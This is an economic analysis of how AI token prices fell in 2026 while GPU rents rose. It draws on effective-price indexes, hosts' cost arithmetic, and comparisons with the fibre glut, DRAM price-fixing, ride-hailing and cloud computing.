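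| Change of model or price | Session cost before | Session cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | $8.04 | $4.06 | −50% |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | $16.08 | $7.17 | −55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at launch to GPT-6.1 Sol | $8.29 | $2.03 | −76% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before and after 30 July | $1.66 | $0.33 | −80% |

The table leaves out a small surcharge. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input rate for text when first storing it in the cache, according to the launch terms Willison quotes.

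Anthropic did not change Fable's input or output price, yet the session became 55% cheaper. Woolf expects a larger saving of 70% to 75% because he puts cached tokens at 96% to 99% of spending. In this example they are 98% of the tokens but only 74% of the bill, since each one is cheap. A longer session would come closer to his figure.

Longer sessions also lower the average price per token, even if list prices stay the same. If the same agent stopped after 20 steps, the session would cost $0.88 with Opus 5, or $1.07 per million tokens. After 100 steps, the average is $0.66 per million tokens, 38% lower, but the customer has paid nine times as much in total. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) quotes OpenRouter's co-founder Chris Clark, who gives the growing use of agents as one reason average prices have fallen.

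### What customers paid on average

Several companies publish an effective price, and all of their figures were much lower by autumn.

| Source | Whose use it covers | Earlier reading | Later reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | American businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.15, March | $0.68, September | −41% |
| Silicon Data | Over 320 open-weight and closed models | $2.07, late May | $0.65, 21 November | −69% |
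| Vercel | Customers of its model service | 100 (April) | 43.3, October report | −57% |
| OpenRouter | Paid use on its marketplace | 100 (week of 5 January) | 17, week of 16 November | −83% |

The Ramp figures come from *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Phillips gives a slightly different peak of $1.22 in late February and a fall of 48% by 22 October, which implies a price of about $0.63. In November, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that the average had dropped another 21% in a month. Ramp's customers include many technology companies, and 1% of the businesses account for 80% of the spending, so a few heavy users can change the average a lot.

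Silicon Data, which also publishes GPU rent indexes, calculates a token expenditure index by combining model prices with usage records from services that route requests to many hosts. According to its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, the index can move because sellers change their prices, customers switch to cheaper or more expensive models, or the set of models in the index changes. The index fell by 18.5% in the week to 21 November.

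The index measures dollars per million tokens, not total spending, but the word "expenditure" in its name has caused confusion. In June, Fortune (2026) cited the index as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. In fact, the average price of a token had doubled, in the same months that chip rents jumped.

The spring evidence on whether chip costs were reaching users is mixed. Silicon Data's index in May suggested that they were, and Vercel's average also rose that month, by almost 20%, but Ramp's was already falling. In the following months, B200 rents kept rising while every series in the table fell, which made it much harder to argue that chip costs were reaching users.

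### Price cuts or cheaper models?

The average token price can fall because sellers charge less or because customers buy cheaper models, but only a price cut helps customers who need the best model.

Ramp's data suggest that much of the fall came from lower prices. Between early August and September, the most advanced models' share of use fell from 53% to 45%. That shift alone could have lowered the average price by at most 15%, even if all other models had been free. But from 1 August, the average price businesses paid OpenAI fell by 38%, to 48 cents, and the average price they paid Anthropic fell by 22%, to 90 cents. Price cuts and heavier caching must account for much of the difference, along with moves to cheaper models among both the most advanced models and the rest.

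The October data support the same conclusion. The most advanced models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5%, while the average price per token fell by 21%. Customers were probably replacing expensive advanced models with cheaper ones of similar quality, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rather than settling for weaker models. Total spending grew by 1.65%, so if the spending and price figures cover the same purchases, token use grew by about 29%.

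Open-weight models can explain little of the decline in Ramp's index because it covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 3.6% of Ramp's businesses used open-weight or Chinese models in September. The threat of losing customers to these models was still one reason for the price cuts, so they had an indirect effect.

By contrast, Vercel's average token price fell 57% between April and October. Most of that fall, and possibly all of it, came from customers choosing open-weight models. These models handled 11% of Vercel's tokens in April, for under 4% of spending, and over 70% of tokens by October. If the average prices of open-weight and other models had each stayed at their April levels, this shift alone would have reduced the overall average by at least 42%.

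#### A worked example from November

EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that from October to November, paid token use rose by 79%, the average price fell by 39% and spending rose by 8%. It gives no source and was published on 26 November, before the month was over. The three figures are consistent with each other. If customers bought 100 million tokens at an average of $1 per million in October, they would have bought 179 million at $0.61 in November, and their spending would have risen from $100 to about $109. That is a 9% rise rather than the reported 8%, but rounding in the other two figures could explain the difference.

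Two very different markets could produce those numbers. In one, every seller cuts its price by 39% and every customer uses 79% more. In the other, no seller changes its price:

| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from a model that costs $2.00 per million | 50 million | 47 million |
| Tokens from a model that costs $0.20 per million | 50 million | 132 million |
| Total spending | $110 | $120 |
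| Average price per million | $1.10 | $0.67 |

The average still falls by 39%, but a customer who keeps using the $2 model saves nothing.

The real November looks more like the second market. EconoTimes mentions higher use of Tencent's Hy4 Flash and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both cheap models. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 129 price cuts and 123 price rises on OpenRouter that month, and about half of the changes returned a model to a price it had had within the previous 30 days. These counts don't weight models by use, so a few cuts to popular models could still have mattered.

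OpenRouter's own data show a slower change. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), token use in the latest four weeks was 39% higher than in the four weeks before, while spending was flat, which implies that the average price fell 28%. From early January to mid-November, use grew 44-fold and spending grew 7.6-fold. The data exclude subscriptions, free models and purchases made directly from developers.

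### How token prices can fall while rents rise

A host can offset higher rent by serving more tokens with each chip. If it wants to keep the same ratio of price to hardware cost, the gain it needs is:

Required increase in tokens per chip-hour = rent multiple ÷ price multiple

If rent doubles and the token price falls by 41%, as Ramp's average did, each chip has to serve about 3.4 times as many tokens (2 ÷ 0.59) for its revenue to rise in proportion to its rent.

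| Change in rent | Price unchanged | Price down 41% | Price down 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 5.9 times |
| Up 38% | 1.4 times | 2.3 times | 8.1 times |
| Doubled | 2.0 times | 3.4 times | 11.8 times |

The gains OpenAI announced in July would let each chip serve about 1.4 times as many tokens. That is enough to offset a 38% increase in rent, but not to cut prices as well.

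Newer chips and smaller models reduced the savings hosts needed from better software. Newer chips serve many more tokens per hour than an H100, so a host can pay a higher rent for one and still spend less per token. Customers also moved to smaller models. A model that uses a fifth as many parameters for each token needs roughly a fifth of the chip time, so even at twice the rent its tokens cost about 60% less to serve. The last column of the table exaggerates the challenge for hosts because much of the 83% fall on OpenRouter came from customers buying tokens that were cheaper to produce.

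Many hosts also weren't paying the new rents. If rents double but 70% of a host's chips are on contracts signed at the old rate, its average rent rises by only 30%. If the host also had a software gain like OpenAI's, its cost per token would still fall by about 10%.

A host can also accept a smaller markup. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Suppose a host with the same ratio charges $1, then its chip rent doubles and it cuts its price to $0.59 without becoming more efficient. Its serving cost rises from $0.15 to at most $0.30, which the new price still covers.

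The open-weight host in the earlier example had a much smaller margin. It charged $0.90 per million tokens and spent $0.69 of that on hardware. If its chip rent doubled and its price fell by 41%, each chip would have to serve 2.6 times as many tokens just to cover the hardware cost.

Phillips concluded in late November, from rising rents and falling token prices, that the AI industry's costs exceeded what it could charge and that the gap was growing. The two trends alone cannot establish this, because it also depends on how many tokens a host gets from an hour of chip time and how much profit it made before. If rent doubled and token prices fell 41% with no efficiency gain, the open-weight host in the examples above would sell at a loss, but the host with Anthropic's cost ratio would still cover its serving costs.

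Luna's price cut shows how quickly a markup can disappear. If OpenAI spent 15 cents to serve Luna tokens that sold for $1 at launch, the announced savings would have lowered that cost to about 10 cents. OpenAI now sells the same tokens for 20 cents. That price covers the cost at the old chip rents, but if rents doubled, the cost would rise to about 20 cents and leave no markup.

### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

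The price of a fixed level of capability fell faster than most of these averages. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate the cost halves about every three months, so a doubling of chip rents would cancel about three months of decline.

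How fast prices fall depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold drop, whereas a rate of 13-fold a year would lower the price about 47-fold in 18 months.

*Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) applies the 13-fold figure to token prices in general, but the average price on OpenRouter fell only about sixfold between January and mid-November. Customers who always buy the newest model don't get the full benefit of the 13-fold trend because they spend part of the savings on better answers. They could notice a rise in chip rents much more than customers whose tasks a two-year-old model can already do.

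#### Did cheaper hardware cause the earlier fall?

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) argues that hardware had almost nothing to do with the fall in token prices. It attributes −0.9% of the fall to GPU hardware and 103.7% to a residual, the part that the measured inputs do not explain. The negative share means that hardware costs pushed prices up slightly. If that were right, chip rents might matter little in future too.

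The evidence is thin. Du's price history has 62 list prices, from GPT-3 in June 2020 to models available in March 2026, and the paper does not explain how it calculated hardware's share of the price drop. That share also looks too small. H100 rents fell by 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, which would account for about 13% of the 600-fold price drop that Du reports, measured on a logarithmic scale. Newer chips that serve more tokens per hour should increase hardware's share further.

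Du credits the residual to better software and model designs, but it can't separate their effect from that of lower markups. If a host halved its markup and changed nothing else, the entire price drop would count toward the residual. Du also finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market with a very cheap model, and attributes the change to competition, which implies that part of the residual is lost profit.

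Du found that prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.5 years for mid-priced models, but found no real trend for flagship models. Time explained only 3% of the variation in flagship prices, based on 12 observations. Du also groups models largely by price, with flagships above $5 per million input tokens. Opus 5.5, at $4, would count as mid-priced, so a developer that makes its best model cheaper can remove it from the flagship group instead of lowering the group's average.

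Even if better software caused nearly all of the fall in token prices between 2020 and early 2026, chip rents could still raise prices whenever they grow faster than software improves.

### What 2026 cannot settle

Nobody knows what tokens would have cost in 2026 if chip rents had not risen. Suppose that better software and smaller models would have cut the cost of an average token by 60% at constant rents. With rents up 38%, the cost falls by only 45%. If competition keeps prices in line with costs, prices also fall by 45%, but customers still pay 38% more than they would have if rents had not risen. Falling token prices therefore don't show how much of the rent increase providers passed on to customers, which could be anything from none to all of it.

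The most direct test of pass-through would compare hosts that sell the same open-weight model, some with old contracts and some paying new rents. If pass-through were strong, the hosts paying new rents would raise their prices or lose money, but no published data link hosts' prices to their contracts. EconoTimes reports that GPU rents outside the hyperscalers rose by 4.4% to 10.9% in November, depending on the chip. Price rises and cuts on OpenRouter were nearly equal in number, so there was no clear response to the higher rents. But a typical price change there was 24%, so an effect of a few per cent would be easy to miss.

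Some sellers also charged more for new models late in the year. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, starts at $3 per million input tokens, according to EconoTimes. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $2 in May. Google mostly uses its own chips, so the increase is more likely due to a better model than to higher GPU rents.

The old contracts that protected hosts in 2026 will also end. A host that rented H100s for a year in October 2025 paid about $1.70 an hour, and by the following March the same contract cost $2.35. These hosts had only begun to renew by the end of 2026, too late to affect most of that year's token prices. The largest developers have contracts of four or five years, so many of them will not pay market rents on their current chips until those chips are old and much less valuable.

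## What comparable industries did

Hosted AI has not yet had a glut, a wave of bankruptcies or a large seller pull back, but older industries have. Long-distance fibre is a test of whether fixed commitments force prices up, and computer memory is a test of whether powerful suppliers do. Ride-hailing is the usual example of introductory pricing. Cloud computing shows how well competition among a few large companies protects buyers.

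### Long-distance fibre

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical cable between cities. Executives cited claims that internet traffic was doubling every 90 days, or growing about 16-fold a year. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, according to an industry official quoted in Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*, an article in the Richmond Federal Reserve's magazine. A high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, a fall of 89% in two years.

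Debt led the companies to cut prices rather than hold them up. PBS's *Boom and bust the telecommunications industry* puts the industry's debt at an estimated $500 billion. Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber optic firms* reports that carriers needed cash to pay their lenders, so they set prices to win the next sale, and that the price of a New York–London contract fell sixfold in a year. In Internet News' *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*, Stephan Beckert, an analyst at the research firm TeleGeography, said prices were driven by "short-term costs, and by the fear of bankruptcy court". The indebted host in the earlier $100 million example cut its price for the same reason.

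Lightwave's *Bandwidth price collapse* reports that wholesale bandwidth prices fell 99% in the two or three years after carriers built their networks. Many carriers had planned for declines of 10% or more a year. At the lower prices, a carrier had to sell 100 times as much capacity to collect the revenue it had expected.

#### Prices after the bankruptcies

Global Crossing, Williams Communications and others filed for bankruptcy, but their cables stayed in the ground. Robert Atkinson of Columbia University told Gerena that companies could buy failed carriers' assets for one cent on the dollar. A buyer who paid so little could make money at prices that had bankrupted the first owner. Wired (2004) reported in September that long-haul prices were still falling. Beckert expected mergers to weaken competition eventually, but he thought the glut would last unless someone removed the cable.

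Mergers among long-distance carriers did not bring prices back up. In 2005, two of the largest carriers agreed to be bought, AT&T by SBC and MCI by Verizon. William Norton, who tracked the price of connecting a network to the rest of the internet, put it at about $200 a month per megabit per second in 2002, $75 in 2005 and $5 in 2010. That service differs from a long-haul link, and better equipment explains part of the fall, but his figures show no sign that the surviving companies could restore the old prices.

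Prices stayed high where customers had only one supplier. A consultant told Gerena that high-speed access in rural areas could cost 10 to 20 times as much as a similar service in cities. The glut was in cables between cities, so it did little to lower prices for customers who could reach those cables only through the local phone company.

#### How similar hosting is

Like the carriers, hosts pay for capacity years ahead and can then serve extra customers cheaply. But a cable lasts for decades, and new equipment at each end can multiply its capacity. An AI chip may be worth running for only five or six years, so a glut of chips would shrink faster. Hosts also had no glut in late 2026.

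The size of any future glut is easy to overstate. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks* found that carriers had swapped and leased so much capacity on each other's cables that the same route could count towards several networks. Excluding these shared miles, the study concluded that the physical building of networks had not been excessive. AI commitments can overlap in the same way, since a host's promise to rent chips and a cloud company's order for those chips are two commitments covering the same set of chips.

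### Computer memory

The DRAM industry is a closer match for AI chips because its many makers dwindled to a few while the product kept improving. Asmat (2016), in *Collusion Along the Learning Curve*, counted 22 companies making 16-megabit chips between 1998 and 2002, 19 making the newer 64-megabit chips and 16 making the 128-megabit generation. Some makers dropped out each time the technology advanced. Others failed later, including Japan's Elpida, which Micron bought in 2013. By 2016, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had about 96% of the market, according to the US appeals court opinion *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (Bencivengo, 2022).

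#### The price-fixing years

The Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005) describes how Samsung and other memory chip makers fixed the prices they charged Dell, Apple, IBM and other computer companies between April 1999 and June 2002. Hynix, Infineon and Elpida also agreed to plead guilty, and the Department of Justice lists fines totaling $729 million for the four companies.

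Asmat, an economist at the department, found that under the cartel the price of the 16-megabit chip, the oldest of three generations, rose by up to 25%, while prices of the two newer generations fell. The price rose where the members' combined share was smallest. They made 76% of the 16-megabit chips, compared with 97% of the newest generation.

Asmat's explanation is that memory makers learn from each batch how to reduce the number of defective chips, which lowers the cost of later batches. Engineers still have a lot to learn about a new chip, so a company that breaks a price agreement and makes more of it gains both sales now and lower costs later. Cheating is less profitable with an old chip because there is little left to learn, so the agreement is easier to keep.

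The cartel also broke down for eight months in 2001, when other members tried to drive Hynix out of business by competing on price. They went back to fixing prices after state-owned banks rescued Hynix.

Buyers of newer chips could have been harmed even though prices were falling. According to one plea agreement, the makers had agreed to "limit the rate of price declines". Buyers can therefore pay too much while prices fall, as may have happened with tokens in 2026.

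#### Higher prices without a proven cartel

Prices rose again in 2016, when only three large makers were left. Bencivengo's opinion relies on the account of the buyers who sued, whose factual claims the court had to accept at that stage. According to the buyers, Samsung held back memory in late 2015 to stop a long fall in prices, but prices kept falling. It cut output again in the third quarter of 2016, allegedly giving up $47 million in immediate profit. This time Micron and SK Hynix followed in the next quarter.

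The three suppliers then let supply grow more slowly than demand, and prices rose sharply until early 2018. Prices fell later that year as the companies sped up production. The court dismissed the case because each company could have decided on its own to follow the market leader, which is legal. When a market has only three suppliers, prices can rise for more than a year without an agreement that a competition authority could punish.

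#### What computer buyers paid

During the memory price-fixing cartel, at least two computer companies raised their prices, while others kept prices the same but put less memory in each machine, according to BetaNews' *Samsung Guilty of Memory Price Fixing* (2005). Tighter usage limits on AI subscriptions similarly give customers less for the same price.

Nobody established how much of the cartel's overcharge reached consumers. People and organisations that bought products containing the chips won a settlement that Law360 put at $310 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (*Elias v. Micron Technology Inc. et al*, 2014) approved it and stressed that it left many disputed questions of fact and law unresolved. In a similar case about optical disc drives, the buyers lost because their expert showed only that pass-through "could have occurred" in theory, as Shearman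 & Sterling's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of DVD Price-Fixing Suit* explains.

There is better evidence that falling chip costs lower computer prices. *The Role of Semiconductor Inputs in IT Hardware Price Decline* (Aizcorbe, Flamm and Khurshid, 2002) attributes most of the fall in computer prices to cheaper chips. *Causes and Economic Consequences of Diminishing Rates of Technical Innovation* (Flamm, 2014) cites estimates that better chips accounted for 40% to 60% of the decline in quality-adjusted computer prices in the late 1990s.

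The memory shortage of 2026 is a test in the other direction. A basic DRAM chip cost $27.50 in October, more than twice its price a year earlier (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). Consumer prices for computers and related devices rose much less, by 3.2% between November 2025 and March 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers*) and by 5.8% between July and October (later Bureau of Labor Statistics figures).

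A small rise in computer prices makes sense when memory is a small part of the price. If memory made up 15% of a laptop's price and the cost of memory doubled, passing on the full increase would raise the laptop's price by 15%. Computer makers may also have had memory in stock or under contract at older prices.

But the index can miss buyers who can no longer find a machine they can afford. PC shipments fell by over 20% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that the research firm IDC expects shipments to fall another 11.2% in 2027 as memory costs push cheap machines out of the market. Someone who wanted a $300 laptop and has to buy a $450 one pays 50% more, even if neither model's price has changed.

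Hosts have an advantage over computer makers because better software can get more tokens from the same chip, while halving a laptop's memory makes the laptop worse. But AI chipmaking is about as hard to enter as memory chipmaking. The only sizeable newcomer to DRAM in recent years, China's CXMT, had state support.

### Ride-hailing

People who call today's AI prices introductory often mention Uber, which used investors' money to subsidize rides for years. The market research firm Rakuten Intelligence found that the average American ride-hailing fare rose by 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, while consumer prices overall rose by about 10%.

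The end of subsidies can explain only part of that 92% increase. In 2018, Uber made an operating loss of $3 billion, while customers paid $49.8 billion for its rides and food deliveries. Prices about 6% higher would have covered the loss if customers had bought as much and drivers had earned no more, though subsidies were much larger than average in some cities and for some kinds of trip.

A shortage of drivers was one reason ride-hailing fares rose. Many drivers stopped working during the pandemic, and in April 2021 Uber announced $250 million in bonuses to bring them back. Two months later, the *New York Times* cited Rakuten data showing that fares had risen by 40% in a year, so much of the increase came during the shortage. New York City had also set minimum pay for drivers in 2019. Rakuten's average may also have risen partly because people took longer trips.

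#### When Uber left Singapore

Ride-hailing in Singapore is a cleaner test of what happens when a rival leaves. In March 2018, Uber sold its South-East Asian business to Grab, its main competitor there, for a 27.5% stake in Grab. Singapore's competition authority found that Grab's fares, net of promotions, rose by 10% to 15% after the sale. Grab also made its loyalty scheme less generous. The authority fined the two companies about S$13 million and ordered Grab to let its drivers work for competitors.

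The Indonesian company Gojek began offering rides in Singapore that November, which shows that a newcomer can enter after a rival leaves. But entering takes a lot of money. Gojek had to attract drivers and passengers at the same time, because passengers are kept waiting when a ride-hailing app has few drivers.

In the United States, ride-hailing fares rose even though Uber and Lyft both stayed in the market. Passengers could compare the two apps in less than a minute, which is easier than testing a new AI model, but this did not prevent large fare increases when both companies were short of drivers and wanted to stop losing money. Uber made its first annual operating profit, about $1.1 billion, in 2023.

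#### Why AI costs behave differently

Technology does not make a driver's time cheaper, so Uber could become profitable only by charging passengers more, paying drivers a smaller share, cutting other spending or selling more rides and deliveries. A host's biggest costs fall as technology improves, so it can instead wait for the cost of a token to drop, as Anthropic seems to have done.

The comparison with ride-hailing is weakest for open-weight models, because a new host doesn't need to build up a network of drivers city by city. It fits the best closed models better, because a customer may have only two or three sellers to choose from. An increase like Grab's would be plausible if one of those sellers left the market. A near-doubling would probably also require a shortage of chips as severe as the 2021 shortage of drivers.

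### Cloud computing

Amazon began renting out computing capacity in 2006. Microsoft and Google followed, and the three came to lead the market. Competition between them peaked in March 2014, when Google cut its computing prices by about 32% and its storage prices by about 68%. Amazon announced large cuts the next day, and Microsoft did so within a week.

David Byrne, Carol Corrado and Daniel Sichel found in *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (2018) that Amazon's cloud prices, adjusted for improvements in the service, fell by about 7% a year for computing and 17% a year for storage between 2009 and 2016. Prices began falling faster in 2014, as Microsoft and Google became serious rivals. Three sellers were therefore enough to bring prices down while two of them were trying to catch up with the first.

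Later price cuts were smaller. The table gives Amazon's list price in its main American region for a general-purpose server with two virtual processors and about 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Date | Amazon's name for the server | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | m1.large | $0.400 |
| April 2014 | m3.large | $0.140 |
| November 2017 | m5.large | $0.096 |
| August 2021 | m6i.large | $0.096 |
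| August 2023 | m7i.large | $0.101 |

The list price fell by 76% in the first ten years and rose by 5% in the next six. Newer servers are faster, so customers still got more for their money. Amazon advertised up to 15% better performance for the price with each of the last two generations, which implies that the price of a given amount of computing fell by at most 5% a year. Large customers also negotiate discounts.

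As Amazon's price cuts slowed, the operating margin of its cloud division rose from about 25% in 2016 to 37% in 2024. Some of the increase may come from selling services that are more profitable than basic servers, but margins would also rise if costs kept falling and competition no longer forced Amazon to pass on as much of the saving.

#### Why customers stayed

In July 2025, after investigating cloud services, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British customers' spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier in a year. Moving data out cost money, and engineers had to rewrite software that relied on one company's services. Microsoft also charged more for some of its software when customers ran it on a rival's cloud. The authority recommended considering special rules for both companies.

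Cloud companies compete hard for a new customer's first project and much less for work that is already running, as the theory of switching costs predicts. Once customers were locked in, they missed out on part of the savings from cheaper hardware, but list prices did not jump. Missed savings are much harder to notice than a price rise.

Cloud computing resembles closed-model hosting in that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell both and offer discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. But a company can usually try another AI model without moving its databases, and open-weight models could not have grown so rapidly in 2026 if only 1% of customers could change models in a year. This difference in switching will shrink if companies build agents that work with only one developer's tools.

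### When prices rose and when they did not

| Episode | Change in price | Capacity | Buyers' alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–New York fibre, 2000–2002 | −89% | Far more than buyers needed | Many carriers |
| Oldest DRAM chip, 1999–2002 | Up to +25% | Cartel held back output | Makers outside the cartel, with 24% of sales |
| Newer DRAM chips, 1999–2002 | Fell | Growing as makers learned | Few makers outside the cartel |
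| Singapore ride-hailing, 2018 | +10% to +15% | Many drivers tied to Grab | Few until Gojek arrived |
| US ride-hailing, 2018–2021 | +92% | Short of drivers by 2021 | Two main apps |
| Amazon server, 2007–2017 | −76% | Growing | Microsoft and Google entering |
| Amazon server, 2017–2023 | +5%, for a faster server | Growing | Two large rivals, but hard to switch |

The large price increases happened when sellers could not or would not supply more and buyers had few alternatives. Drivers were scarce in 2021, whereas memory makers limited their own output in 2016 and could end the shortage whenever they chose.

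Heavy debt did not raise prices in any of the four industries. In fibre, it led carriers to cut prices, because they had capacity to sell and bills to pay. When carriers went bankrupt, prices still did not rise, because new owners could buy the cables cheaply and keep using them.

Having few sellers was not enough to raise prices while the product was improving quickly. Cartel members made nearly all of the newest memory chips and still could not stop their price from falling. Prices did rise for the older chip, where progress had slowed. Amazon's server prices stopped falling once its rivals were established and customers found it hard to leave. When costs are dropping fast, powerful suppliers are more likely to slow the fall in prices than to raise them.

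Hosted AI in 2026 was progressing rapidly, as new memory chips had, and anyone could copy part of the product, which they could not do in any of the four industries. But chips were as scarce as drivers had been in 2021. According to Hunt, IDC does not expect the memory shortage to ease until late 2028, so hosts may need technical progress to offset scarcity for another two years.
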